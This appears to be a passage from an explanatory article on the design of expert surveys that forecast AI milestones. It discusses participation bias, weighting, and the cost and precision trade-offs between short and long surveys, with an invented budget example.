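The economists fall into three experience groups, which make up 31%, 44% and 26% of the sample but 15%, 28% and 57% of the sampling frame. Weighting the sample to match the frame multiplies the variance of estimates by about 1.5, so the 69 economists provide roughly the precision of 46. Weighting by continent as well probably reduces the precision further.

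Weighting can't correct for characteristics that the researchers haven't measured. A senior American economist who agreed to take part is weighted to represent several who refused, but may be more interested in AI than they are. Murphy and colleagues went further than most by checking for ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk. Among LEAP's respondents, 28% had such ties, compared with 14% of the people invited. People from leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Correcting for these differences hardly changed LEAP's main results.

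Short surveys have similar gaps. Grace and colleagues compared random samples of people who did and didn't respond in 2023. Researchers working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, which may have made the combined forecast slightly too late, since researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others.

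AI Impacts described its topic only as "the future of AI progress" to try to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they responded. A longer survey can't be as vague, because people deserve to know what they are agreeing to. An invitation that mentions checks on the consistency of probabilities might attract people who are comfortable with probabilities and put off the rest. The survey would then find fewer contradictions than exist among experts in general.

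### A budget of 500 expert-hours

Surveys with different designs can cost similar amounts. If the 147 experts who finished the economic survey each spent eight hours on it at $100 an hour, they would have received about $118,000 in total. AI Impacts' 2,778 respondents in 2023 would have received at most about $139,000 in total. The following invented example shows what a team gains and loses with each kind of survey.

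The team can pay for 500 hours of experts' time and wants forecasts of HLMI and FAOL for 2046. It makes these assumptions:

- A short survey with one of the two questions takes 15 minutes, and adding the other takes 3 more.
- A long survey with both questions, further linked questions, reconciliation and written reasons takes two hours.
- Experts' forecasts for each milestone have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.
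- Of those who answer both questions, 35% contradict themselves, the minimum suggested by AI Impacts' 2023 answers.

As in the combined design described earlier, half of the experts start with HLMI and half with FAOL. The group estimate for each milestone uses only the answers from experts who were asked about it first. With n such answers, the standard error of the estimate is 30 / √n.

| Design | People | First answers per milestone | Standard error, in points | Contradictions found | Contradictions discussed with the respondent |
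|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question each | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Both questions, no further checks | 1,667 | 833 | 1.0 | 583 | 0 |
| Both questions, with the long survey for a random tenth | 1,064 | 532 | 1.3 | 372 | 37 |
| Long survey for everyone | 250 | 125 | 2.7 | 88 | 88 |

Three extra minutes of questions per person reveal 583 contradictions and barely affect the standard error. Giving everyone the long survey, which also asks people what they meant, makes the standard error almost three times as large as that of the one-question survey.

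Whether that loss matters depends on participation bias, which doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Suppose every design overestimates the group's average by 5 points because of who responds. Combining this with the standard error gives a typical error of

√(0.9² + 5²) ≈ 5.1 points

for the one-question survey and

√(2.7² + 5²) ≈ 5.7 points

for the long one. Eight times as many people then make the estimate only slightly more accurate. If the long survey also had a larger bias, say 8 points, its typical error would be about 8.4, and most of the difference would come from who took part.

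The budget also leaves out the work of finding respondents. If 14% of those invited finish a short survey, as in AI Impacts' 2023 round, getting 2,000 respondents takes about 14,000 invitations. If 3% finish the long survey, getting 250 takes about 8,000. A small field may have too few experts to invite, even when there is money left to survey more.

### Checking a random subsample

Giving the long survey to a random tenth of respondents keeps most of the precision of a short survey and still produces 37 explanations. That many explanations are enough to find the common reasons for a contradiction, but too few to measure how common each one is. If 30% of the 37 had confused feasibility with adoption, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points.

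The team could get more explanations for the same money by choosing all 106 people in the tenth from respondents whose answers conflict. But it would have no control group of consistent respondents.

Subsampling works best if researchers send a separate, paid invitation to the long part after the short survey. People who expected 15 minutes would resent two hours, and many would leave. Some will decline the second invitation, but the researchers will already have their forecasts from the short survey. They can then compare the HLMI dates given by those who accepted and those who declined, which is more direct evidence of bias than comparing citation counts. This comparison wasn't possible in the economic survey, because the economists who declined gave no forecasts.

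### Spreading questions across respondents

AI Impacts saves time by giving each person only some of the questions. In 2023, each respondent got four of the 39 narrow tasks, and each task still received around 250 estimates. Asking everyone about every task would have made that part of the survey almost ten times as long.

This saves time at the cost of overlap. If the software draws k of m tasks at random for each person, the chance that someone gets both tasks in a particular pair is

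k(k − 1) / (m(m − 1)).

A respondent who gets four of 39 tasks at random has a 12 / 1,482 chance, or about 0.8%, of seeing both tasks in a given pair. Two of AI Impacts' tasks were to replicate a published machine learning study and to carry out a new one and write the paper. Most people would expect AI to manage the replication first, so a researcher might want to ask anyone who predicted the reverse to explain. But if the software chose the tasks at random, only about 20 of the 2,778 respondents would have seen both.

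Assigning linked tasks to the same respondents keeps the overlap without lengthening the survey. If everyone who gets the replication task also gets the new study, about 250 people answer both, and each person still answers only four questions. However, this leaves fewer respondents for other combinations of tasks, and the first linked answer may influence the second.

LEAP instead spreads its questions over twelve monthly surveys of 44 minutes each. These add up to almost nine hours a year, slightly more than the economic survey required at once. Shorter sessions may produce fewer answers from tired experts, and an expert who leaves after three waves has still contributed three sets of forecasts. But if linked questions fall in different months, news can change an expert's mind between them. LEAP could avoid this by keeping linked questions in the same wave.
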